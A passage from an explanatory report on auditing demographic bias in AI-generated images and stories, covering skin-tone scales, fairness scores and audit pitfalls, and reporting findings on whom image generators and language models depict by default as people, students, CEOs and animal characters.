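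Sometimes a skew is too large for labelling errors to explain. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of how emotion words change the faces that eight models generate, argues that if the models had matched the reference population, the labelling software would have had to make errors as large as the gaps the audit found. One possible error was confusing Asian and white faces, but the software almost never did this when the researchers checked it on generated faces. They also repeated the test with near-synonyms and in Chinese, and the faces shifted in the same direction.

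### When race labels and skin tone seem to disagree

Skin tone is an alternative to racial categories, and software can measure it from the pixels. Balestri's program first corrected each picture for coloured light, using the bright parts of the background to estimate what white should look like. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, averaged the most common skin colours, and found the nearest shade on three scales. The Monk scale has ten shades, from light to dark. The PERLA scale has eleven, with higher numbers for lighter skin. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, which dermatologists based on how skin reacts to the sun.

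Gemini's results look contradictory. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images as white, but the average skin tone for the prompt "a person" was 5.14 on the Monk scale, close to the middle. GPT Image's average for the same prompt was 3.52.

Both of Gemini's figures could be right. Race labels depend on facial features and hair as well as skin colour, and people seen as white vary a good deal in skin tone. The middle of the Monk scale also isn't a boundary between racial groups. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) counts shade 5 as "light" when it divides the scale in two and as "fair", the middle category, when it divides it in three. On the PERLA scale, the same Gemini pictures averaged 7.82 out of 11, which is towards the light end. On the Fitzpatrick scale, just over half were type III and 28% were lighter.

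One of the figures may instead be misleading. DeepFace may have labelled some Latino or Middle Eastern faces as white, or make-up may have darkened the measured skin. Almost everyone in these pictures was a woman, and Balestri noticed that the models often gave women blush and warm make-up on parts of the face that the skin-tone program measures. Researchers could use the public pictures to test the first idea by asking people to label race without seeing DeepFace's labels, and the second by comparing skin tone on the forehead and cheeks.

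Balestri also uses make-up to explain a broader finding that the women had darker measured skin than the men. Part of this difference may come from pooling the two systems' images. Gemini drew mostly women and darker skin, while GPT Image drew mostly men and lighter skin, so combining them would link women with darker skin even if neither system did so by itself. The averages for GPT Image's prompts don't show the pattern, since "someone" produced the most women and the lightest skin on the Monk scale. Comparing men and women within each system would show how much of the difference comes from pooling.

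Chatbots that accept pictures can label skin tone too. Maurya and colleagues compared three of them with human volunteers on 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. The best of the three, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, then labelled about 2,500 generated portraits. About a third of these came from another OpenAI model, so the labeller and the generator may share some biases. The human comparison was also limited, because the researchers recruited volunteers through QR codes in two buildings at a Munich university, and only 60 of the roughly 210 people who started the survey finished it.

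Perceived labels have limits that better accuracy can't remove. A tool that offers only "man" and "woman" can't label anyone as non-binary. Its labels also can't show whether viewers in Lagos and Bologna would label a face the same way. To find that out, the auditor has to ask people in both places.

### Turning labels into a score

Four scores are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same counts. The first two apply to one group at a time:

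*difference = share in the pictures − share in the benchmark*

*ratio = share in the pictures / share in the benchmark*

The other two describe the whole distribution:

*total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the size of each difference*

*entropy = −(the sum, over all groups, of p × log p) / log(number of groups)*

In the last formula, *p* is a group's share of the pictures, and a group with no pictures adds nothing. Entropy is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when one group has all the pictures.

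Balestri's race counts for GPT Image were 1,550 white people, 38 Black, 6 Latino, 6 Asian and none Middle Eastern. The table compares these counts with an equal 20% share for each group, which simplifies the arithmetic but would be hard to defend as a benchmark.

| Score | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, Black people | 2.4% − 20% | −17.6 points | How much of the group's expected share is missing |
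| Ratio, Black people | 2.4% / 20% | 0.12 | How many pictures the shortage affects |
| Total variation distance | ½ × (76.9 + 17.6 + 19.6 + 19.6 + 20) points | 0.77 | Which groups are missing |
| Entropy | 0.161 / log 5 | 0.10 | Which group dominates, and any benchmark other than equal shares |

A group that should make up 4% of the pictures but never appears has a difference of −4 points, and so does a group that should make up 50% but makes up 46%. Their ratios are 0 and 0.92, which shows that the first group is missing entirely. But ratios exaggerate trivial gaps in very small groups, so an auditor should report both the difference and the ratio.

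The total variation distance is the fraction of pictures that would have to switch groups to match the benchmark. GPT Image and Gemini have almost the same distance, 77% and 76%, although Gemini drew no Black or Asian people and GPT Image drew no Middle Eastern people.

Entropy can make a clear skew look small. GPT Image's split of 71% men and 29% women has an entropy of 0.87, which sounds close to balanced. A model that drew 71% women would get the same score. Entropy also gives equal shares a perfect score, even where another benchmark would fit the request better. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such audits, criticizes automated audits for often adopting equal representation as their target without justifying it.

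Small samples also inflate scores that ignore direction. A generator with a true rate of 50% men usually won't produce exactly five men in ten pictures, and its total variation distance from an even split will average 0.12. With 400 pictures the average falls to 0.02. If a small audit is followed by a larger one, the score can therefore improve even though the generator hasn't changed.

None of these scores shows how groups are spread across pictures of several people. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* gives an example from FLUX.1-dev, using pictures of two to four people. One existing correction method brought the racial totals close to equal shares, cutting the largest deviation from 0.75 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 is perfect balance. But the average entropy within each picture, counting race and gender together, fell from 0.52 to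 0.29, because the method pushed everyone in a picture towards the same group. An auditor of group scenes should calculate entropy for each picture as well as for the whole set.

### Faults that can invalidate an audit

Girrbach and colleagues kept 2,293,295 of about 3.2 million pictures after removing those with no people or with people of different genders. This is a reasonable way to get one label per picture, but it excludes scenes in which men and women appear together. A discard rate that is high or varies between prompts is a warning sign, so an auditor should report the rate for each prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* replaced only 68 of its 15,000 pictures, too few to matter. Balestri discarded none but labelled only the largest face in each picture, which left out anyone in the background.

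A consumer app may rewrite the prompt or draw on the user's earlier chats, in which case the audit measures the whole product and not just the image model. The Mind the Product test used a new account with memory and personal settings switched off, and a separate chat for each prompt. If the same prompts give a different demographic mix from a second account or through the API, something other than the image model is probably affecting the result.

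The pictures in a sample may not be independent. If the random starting point is fixed, or the service returns stored results, 400 requests may produce far fewer than 400 different pictures. Duplicates are a sign of this. A company may also update its model during the audit. The auditor can check for this by comparing the first half of the pictures with the second, but only if every picture has a date.

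An overall accuracy figure can hide labelling errors that all go one way, as when software is nearly perfect on men and poor on women. The auditor should therefore have people check a random sample from each group the software reports, including the small ones. If half of the people it labels as Asian look white, the count for that group is useless even when overall accuracy is 98%.

Some audit papers contain internal inconsistencies. The raw counts in *Beyond the Prompt* list 94 men and 16 women among 100 "corporate" paramedics from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the share of men may be 94% or 84%. Maurya and colleagues start with 2,520 pictures, remove 15 and report that 2,515 remain. Balestri's paper names two formulas for finding the nearest skin shade, and they can pick different shades for the same face. The first two errors are too small to change the main findings. The third could affect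 every skin-tone average in the study, and a reader would have to run the published code to find out which formula produced them.

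## What image generators show when asked for a person, worker or student

Most audits of image generators find that the default person is young and light-skinned. They agree much less about gender, which varies with the model, the role and sometimes a single word in the prompt. The audits described here tested still-image generators, and their figures may not hold for video generators.

### Early findings, 2013 to 2023

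Researchers were counting who appears in pictures of jobs before image generators existed. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations, collected in July 2013, with US employment statistics. On average, women made up about 45% of the people pictured for a job with equal numbers of men and women. Some jobs had much larger gaps. Women made up 27% of American CEOs but only 11% of the people in the results for "CEO", according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

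Early image generators could differ much more from the actual workforce. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100 faces for each occupation they tested. Software classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of real developers in the US were white. White people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs, but the model drew most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white. Exaggerating the workforce figures would not produce this reversal, which Bianchi and colleagues connect with prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

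*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 96,000 images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and found that all three models overrepresented whiteness and masculinity. DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to *See how biased AI image models are*, href.leiden.digital's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

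Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a front-facing photo of a person" and scored how closely the 50 results resembled its pictures of particular groups. Higher scores mean greater similarity. The "person" pictures scored 0.64 against men and 0.59 against women, a small gap that doesn't measure how many of the 50 people were men. The gap between continents was much larger, with 0.71 for people from Europe and 0.43 for people from Africa.

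### Gender differs from model to model

Later evidence does not support a general male default. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model generated 1,000 faces from the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and software labelled the faces.

| Model | Developers | Women | Under 40 | Black | Black women under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
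| Proteus V0.3 | Western | 3.0% | 91.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 82.1% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17.2% | 97.4% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| FLUX-Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 93.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 98.1% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82.2% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
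| World population | | 49.7% | 62.7% | 16.9% | about 5.3% |

The share of women ranges from 3% to 95% across models, and a model's home region explains very little of this variation. Both the Western and Chinese groups include a model that drew fewer than 13% women and another that drew more than 80%.

The language of the prompt can matter more. Kolors drew women 46% of the time when prompted in English, but only 0.3% with a gender-neutral prompt in Chinese. The other three Chinese models showed no such effect. An auditor who tested Kolors only in English would have called it one of the most balanced models.

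Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, also found no general male default, although they expected one. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then made 1,344 portraits with Stable Diffusion XL, Midjourney 6.1 and DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft Bing). They made half in early March 2025 and half about four weeks later to reduce the chance that a brief fluctuation in one product would distort the result. Their main figures combine the two rounds, so they don't show whether the results changed between them.

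Of the 192 portraits of "a person", 73% showed women. The share was 48% for DALL·E 3, 84% for Midjourney and 88% for Stable Diffusion XL. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that their full prompt, "color portrait photograph of a person", may have favoured women. *BiasIG* gives some support to this, because it found Stable Diffusion XL relatively balanced by sex with other prompts.

### Youth and light skin are more consistent

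All eight models in the table drew too many people under 40 compared with the world's population. In six of them, people aged 20 to 39 alone made up more than 80% of the faces. The models also drew too few older people compared with the populations of the US, Europe or China.

Most of the models also drew too many white people, but here the size of the gap depends more on which population is used for comparison. Proteus, SANA and Kolors each drew white people more than 80% of the time, while about 11% of the world's population is white. SANA's results are much closer to the populations of the US and Europe, where its developers might expect many of its users to live. The same reasoning can't justify the results from Kolors, a Chinese model, since about 91% of China's population is Han Chinese. Hunyuan-DiT, also a Chinese model, drew Asian people about 90% of the time, so image generators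 don't inevitably default to white people.

*BiasIG* likewise found that race and age were the main problems among eight open models, including Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Σ and Playground 2.5. All but the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were relatively balanced by sex. The two commercial systems that Balestri tested, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, differed sharply in the gender balance of their images, but both drew mostly white people.

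Separate counts for age, gender and race can hide how rarely some combinations appear. Of the people Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew, 97.4% were young, 17.2% were women and 13.9% were Black. If those traits were unrelated, young Black women would appear in 2.3% of its pictures (0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139), but they appeared in 0.6%. Four other models drew no young Black women, but a count by race alone would have revealed this, because those models drew hardly any Black people of either sex.

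### One added word can change who appears

Weinmann and colleagues also asked for "a competent person" and "a warm person", because people tend to associate competence with men and warmth with women. "Competent" is a term of praise that applies to almost any job, so the results are some evidence of how these models depict an ideal person. The last column compares the "competent" prompt with the plain one.

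| Model | Women, "person" | Women, "warm person" | Women, "competent person" | Contrast for "competent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% | −20 points |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% | −42 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% | −88 points |

When "competent" was added to the prompt, the share of women in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures fell from nearly nine in ten to none in 64. Adding "warm" changed the shares by about six percentage points at most, so the effect of "competent" does not come merely from adding a word. But "warm" is an imperfect comparison because it can also refer to temperature, which may lead a model to draw someone dressed for cold weather.

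Adding "competent" to the prompt "person" halved the number of women in Midjourney's images, to 42%. Weinmann and colleagues report no overrepresentation of men in these images, as the share of women is not significantly different from an even split. That is correct for an audit that compares "competent person" with equal shares, but this comparison does not measure the drop.

Across the three models, the share of men nearly tripled, from 27% to 77%. The paper describes men as nine times more likely to appear, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the ratio of men to women in one condition divided by the ratio in the other.

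Emotion words in the prompt also change who appears. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* repeated its prompt with six emotion words, producing 56,000 faces in total. Across the eight models, men made up an average of about 58% of the faces when the prompt named no emotion, 74% for "sad" and 73% for "fearful". People more often associate sadness and fear with women, so that stereotype does not explain the increase in men.

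The default towards youth also weakened. "Angry" cut the share of people aged 20 to 39 from 80% to 40% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%. "Disgusted" raised the share of white people from 49% to 81%. "Happy" had the smallest effect overall. To check whether an angry expression made young faces look older to the software, the researchers tested it on faces they had requested at specific ages. It seldom put young, middle-aged or old people in the wrong age group under any of the emotions.

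### What the person is doing

When a prompt names an activity, the models agree about gender much more. The 2.29 million pictures that Girrbach and colleagues analysed came from Flux, Flux-Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the Medium and Large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompts described "a person", "a friend" or someone equally unspecified. These are the average shares of women across the five models for some groups of activities:

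| Activity | Women |
|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% |
| Crafts | 85% |
| Shopping | 83% |
| Television | 13% |
| Films | 10% |
| Computer games | 9% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |
| Mowing | 3% |

The five models produced similar proportions, but they belong to only two families, so models from other developers might differ. Some of these figures exaggerate real differences. Women do more of the grocery shopping, for example, and men mow more lawns. But differences in viewing habits could not plausibly explain why about nine in ten of the film and television viewers depicted were men. Men were also the majority across all the prompts combined, which an audit of only baby care and shopping would have missed.

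*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on scenes such as an apartment fire, a car accident and a riverside drowning. The models were GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini-3.1-flash-image-preview, FLUX.2-pro, FLUX.1-dev, Seedream-5, Qwen-Image-2 and Qwen-Image-2512. When the prompt did not specify demographic traits, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men.

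The emergency accounts for part of this gender skew. Gender shares were on average 27 points from an even split in the emergency scenes and 15 points in matched scenes without an emergency. An even split may be the wrong benchmark here, since men make up a disproportionate share of real drowning and road-accident victims. The models also varied widely. Gemini was 9 points from an even split, while FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 were about 45 points away, out of a maximum of 50.

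These scenes are an exception to the young, light-skinned default. Of the people shown in danger, 57% were middle-aged and 68% had medium skin tones. Old people and dark-skinned people were still rare, at 8% and 5%. The skin tone result is less certain than the gender result. Three chatbots labelled the pictures by majority vote, and the paper's accuracy figures cover people's behaviour, not their skin tone. Smoke and shadow could also make skin look darker.

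Tang and colleagues then specified the bystander's gender and counted how often the bystander helped. Male bystanders helped in 61.5% of pictures and female bystanders in 55.6%. Even if a developer balanced the number of men and women in these scenes, the pictures could still show men helping more often.

### Students

The best-documented example for students is the medical student, whom DALL-E 2 usually depicted as a white woman. In *Portrayal of Medical Students in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images*, Bui, Onuh and colleagues (2026) studied 300 pictures they had generated with DALL-E 2 in February 2023 from the prompt "medical student". Two researchers labelled the people by eye, and the team compared them with students who entered US medical schools between 2019 and 2023.

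| Group | DALL-E 2's medical students | Real US entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 76% | 54% |
| White people | 74% | 53% |

The skew favours a historically privileged group by race but not by gender. In the tests reported from *Stable Bias*, the same model drew white men almost every time for "CEO", so its default gender can vary by role. The result for medical students may also depend on the model version or the prompt wording, since Bui and colleagues cite an Australian study in which DALL-E more often drew them as light-skinned men.

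None of the 300 students looked Native American or Pacific Islander, and none looked older than 40. The two researchers often disagreed about exact age groups, but showing students as young by default is mostly accurate anyway.

Bui and colleagues also found that more than 80% of Black and Latino students wore scrubs, compared with 61% of white students. White students more often wore white coats or collared shirts. The researchers see the white coat as a sign of professional authority. But only 19 of the students were Black and 12 Latino, and most white students wore scrubs too, so this is weak evidence for a general claim about status.

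There is much less evidence about other students. In *Generative AI Results and Reality*, Aminee and Taylor (2024) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the prompt "Show a class of graduate students" five times each. They compared the pictured students' gender and race with national enrolment data, and their ages with data from a university in the western United States. They scored each product by its average absolute gap from these figures, which doesn't show whether a class had too many women or too few. Fifteen pictures are also a very small sample, even if each one contains many students.

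The link between women and education may extend beyond DALL-E 2. Schools and student living were among the five kinds of setting in which the models that Girrbach and colleagues tested drew the highest share of women. This is only indirect evidence about students, because a person in a school may be a teacher.

### Scientists, and how viewers react

Images of scientists look very different from these images of students. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) found that portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed almost exclusively white men, who tended to be older. Weinmann and colleagues report that the pictures were made with Midjourney in 2023. They are therefore evidence about an early version, but they show that a youthful default can disappear when the prompt names a senior-sounding profession.

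Messingschlager and Appel also ran an experiment with 495 people on how viewers react to such pictures. Participants judged pictures of college students to be less biased if the researchers introduced them as AI-generated. The label did not have this effect for pictures of older people, and participants reported more moral outrage if they believed AI rather than a person had made the pictures. Since viewers' reactions depend on who appears in a picture and who they think made it, a company can't rely on user complaints to reveal a skew.

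Skewed pictures may influence even viewers who don't object to them. In the 2015 search study, participants estimated the share of women in a job, then saw manipulated image results two weeks later and estimated it again. According to the University of Washington, the pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, and participants' earlier opinions counted for far more. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted. They also found that people illustrating a business presentation tended to choose a picture that matched the job's majority gender. Users might choose the same way from a varied set of generated pictures, and the ones they publish would then be more skewed than the full set.

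### Objects with no people in them

A demographic default can affect even pictures that contain no people. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 8,000 pictures of cars, laptops, sofas and five other products with GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL. They prompted each model for every product 20 times without naming a group and 20 times for each of nine groups, as in "car for women". They then used a chatbot to record features such as colour and body type, and measured how much each group's pictures differed from those generated without naming a group.

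The measure is 0 when two sets of pictures have the same mix of features and 1 when they have nothing in common. On average, the plain designs were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). So adding "for white people" changed a product less than adding "for women" did, which is a visual counterpart of markedness.

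Choi and colleagues also list men as a default group, but the evidence for this is weaker. The plain designs from Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL were closest to the versions for men, but those from FLUX.2 Pro were closer to the versions for women. Averaged over all five models, the score for men was 0.266, almost the same as for Asian people (0.269) and young adults (0.270).

Bianchi and colleagues found a similar geographical default in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared its pictures of "a front door" with versions for North America, Asia and Africa, and 99% were closest to the North American version. Most front doors are outside North America, so a user who wants a picture of an ordinary door in Lagos has to name the place.

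## What language models write when asked for a person or a student

Anyone auditing a language model's stories has to infer a character's demographics from the words, because there is no face for software to classify. Pronouns and titles usually indicate gender, and first names hint at both gender and race. Sometimes the text states a trait, such as religion or age. The character's role matters too, because a model could write about many people from one group and still cast nearly all of them as the person who needs help. Researchers look for the same cues in generated résumés and admission essays.

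The direction of the bias varies. In 2023, five models wrote mostly about students with typically white names and gave struggling students names like Maria and Juan. Models from 2024 and 2025 hardly ever made a talking animal female. But six models tested in 2026 portrayed most American chief executives as women.

### Working out who a pronoun refers to

Software that counts pronouns has to decide who each one refers to, a task called *coreference resolution*. In "The farmer asked the pig whether she was hungry", "she" could refer to either of them. "They" is even harder because it may refer to a group or one non-binary person.

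*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT 3.5 to pick out names and gender words from generated stories. At first the model found 80% of the gender references and handled "they" poorly. After extra training on 150 hand-labelled stories, it found 97%.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) checked their software's labels by hand on 200 stories about animals. The software was about 95% accurate overall, but one in five of its "female" labels was wrong. If that error rate holds for the whole study, the true share of female characters is about 1.7%, not the reported 2.2%.

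### Turning a first name into a probability

To estimate race, Shieh and colleagues matched first names with Florida voter records, in which 27 million people state their own race:

*probability of a group, given a name = voters in the group with that name / all voters with that name*

About 72% of the Marias in these records are Latino, so each Maria in a story adds 0.72 to the Latino total and 0.28 to the totals for other groups. This method avoids counting every John as white, but it also limits how high a group's share can go. John counts as 88% white and Sarah as 83%, so a model that used only those two names would have a measured white share of 83% to 88%, even if every character were white. The five models' white shares were between 71% and 84% on prompts with no power difference between characters, which is closer to the result for an all-white cast than the percentages suggest.

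The scores also depend on who lives in Florida. Pierre comes out as 68% Black, Akira as 62% Black and Liz as 80% Latino, although many readers would imagine a Frenchman, a Japanese person and a white woman. The voter records have no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated the probabilities for these groups from the nationalities of people with Wikipedia biographies. The names of 99.98% of named characters appear in the records, but this doesn't show that readers would perceive the characters as the scores suggest.

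### Star students and struggling students

Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Of these, 150,000 were about students, across 15 school subjects. Half of the student stories came from prompts asking for "an American student who excels" in a subject, and the other half from prompts asking for an American star student who mentors a struggling one.

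| Name | Likeliest group | Excels, alone in the story | Star | Struggling | Struggling / star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | Latino | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Latino | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |
| Priya | Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.4 |
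| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Assuming each story had one student in each role, 18% of the struggling students were named Maria, compared with 0.5% of the star students. Both groups come from the same set of stories, so the comparison doesn't require a population benchmark.

White girls fared best across the five models, typically appearing as the star student about four times as often as the struggling one. In the audit by Bui and colleagues, DALL-E 2's usual medical student was also white and female, so the privileged default for students in this period depended more on race than on gender.

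Amari and Priya are exceptions, but PaLM 2 wrote all of their star roles. Amari also shows that a large count can come from a single model that uses the name often.

The study found that Claude 2.0 was 1,308.6 times more likely to portray Latino male students as struggling than as stars. The researchers calculated this ratio by keeping only names above a given probability of being Latino, then dividing the group's share of struggling students by its share of stars. They repeated this for cut-offs from 1% to 100% and took the median. Stricter cut-offs leave fewer names, and the number of stars can fall to almost zero.

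In a 2025 extended abstract, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast "Juan" as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star once. The full paper's tables show that these counts also include stories about work and relationships, so some of these characters are probably patients or new employees. The ratio between the two counts is very uncertain because Juan was a star only once. A count of one is statistically compatible with an expected count anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true ratio could be about 250 or more than 50,000.

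The direction of the skew is therefore beyond doubt, but its size is very uncertain. In Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI's Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024), co-author Faye-Marie Vassel spoke of a "thousand-fold magnitude in some contexts". The table has nearly 9,000 struggling students named Sarah or John, so her figure does not mean that the models almost always gave the struggling part to a minority student, though a reader could easily take it that way.

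The wording of the prompt may explain part of the result. It called the star "American" but gave the struggling student no nationality, which could suggest that the struggling student came from another country. In several stories, that student did. Claude's Maria had just moved from Mexico, yet needed help in Spanish class, and ChatGPT 4's Ahmed was a foreign student from Cairo. A prompt about "two American students, one a star and one struggling" would test this explanation. But the wording can't explain the whole result, because the models also rarely chose Maria, Juan or Jamal when the prompt asked for a single successful American student.

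All five models are now several generations old. The study is still good evidence that a model can include a group yet give it a lower-status role, but it doesn't show what roles today's models give the students they write about.

### What stories about animals show

Finkley and colleagues tested newer models on animal characters, which have no demographic statistics for a model to copy. They asked each model to continue lines such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'", varying the animal, the setting and the sampling temperature, and collected 23,800 completions. In 57% of them the main character had no gender, because the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. The main character was male in 41% and female in 2%.

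| Author | No gender | Male | Female | Male share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
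| All six models, river stories only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| People, river stories only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

The human row comes from an earlier survey by the data-journalism site The Pudding, in which 1,327 people completed almost the same sentence. The paper reports that models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but its model figure also covers farms, kitchens and shops, while people saw only the river version. On river stories alone, the difference is a little under fivefold. The models also wrote fewer male characters than people did in those stories, so the male skew appears only among characters who have a gender.

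The survey is a point of comparison, not a standard of fairness. Its respondents were mostly readers of one website, and their stories had three male animals for every female one.

Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). The study didn't test this, and the table complicates the idea that neutral wording replaces female characters in particular. OLMo avoided gender most often, yet its gendered characters were almost as balanced as those written by people. Mistral also avoided gender often, and produced only nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats.

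Animals are useful for auditing defaults because workforce statistics can't justify a tendency to make bears male. Finkley and colleagues also expected developers to have paid less attention to animals than to stories about doctors or flight attendants, so a skew could survive in animal stories after training had removed it elsewhere.

That same advantage makes it risky to generalise to people. A writer can call a pig "it" for a whole story, but not a surgeon, and the models almost never used "they" for a single animal. The paper cites research showing that female human characters became steadily more common in twentieth-century children's books while female animals did not. It also cites a 2024 study by Laura Spillner, in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women even in some jobs that men dominate. The animal study is best read as a warning that a model can look balanced, or even lean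 towards women, on one kind of character and lean heavily towards men on another. The study doesn't cover race.

### Invented people and real populations

Companies and researchers also ask models for *personas*, profiles of invented people who stand in for survey respondents or test users. A skewed default can distort the results if someone treats the personas as a sample of the public. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona research, found that 43% of the work it examined aimed at a general population without defining it further, which makes it hard to choose a benchmark to compare the personas against.

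In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to fit each set. The models had to state the person's gender, race, age and five other traits. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
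| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 62.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

As with image generators, the models differed on gender but mostly defaulted to young white people. Average ages ranged from 28 to 32, and most of the personas lived in big American cities. Claude was the partial exception on race, since about 35% of its personas were Asian.

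Another model had produced the questionnaire answers while simulating a group of students who were 79% female, so the answers were not demographically neutral and may have pulled the results towards women and young people. But all five models received the same answers, so the answers can't explain why the share of women ranged from 0% in one model's output to 91% in another's.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude, a shift that an audit using only ordinary personalities would have missed. The researchers know of no evidence linking that score to being non-binary, and they worry that the models are treating a minority identity as a sign of disorder.

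The most recent models can differ sharply from population figures in the other direction. For *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to create an American CEO 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. Thirty characters is a small sample, but a model equally likely to create a woman or a man would produce at least 77% women only about 0.3% of the time.

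That was one example from a set of 51,840 characters, covering six roles in 12 places. The labelling software recorded a trait only if the text stated it, not if a name merely suggested it. When the prompts left demographics open, gender was the only trait that came up often enough to compare all six models. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran a second version that required the models to state each character's race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but left the choice of each to the model.

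The results were compared with the local population using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Averaged over the three traits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Sampling error alone would produce a score of about 0.03 at most.

A model would score 0.55 on a trait if all its characters belonged to one group that made up a quarter of the population. It would score below 0.32 if that group made up more than half. The models' scores therefore suggest that they often chose smaller groups when they had to name a trait, although the score itself does not show whether a model favored larger or smaller groups. These results also do not show what the models do by default, because asking for a trait can change the answer.

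### How varied the invented people are

Developers can make personas match a population by setting some traits in advance. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes drawing age, sex, race and state from US census data before a language model adds anything. The personas then match the population only on those four traits, and the model may still skew the traits it adds, such as jobs or opinions.

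*PersonaFactory* (2026) is a bank of 743,010 profiles of invented people from 177 countries. Its developers balanced gender by design, with 48.9% women and 49.1% men. But the people are younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than a representative population, and many are students or work in technology.

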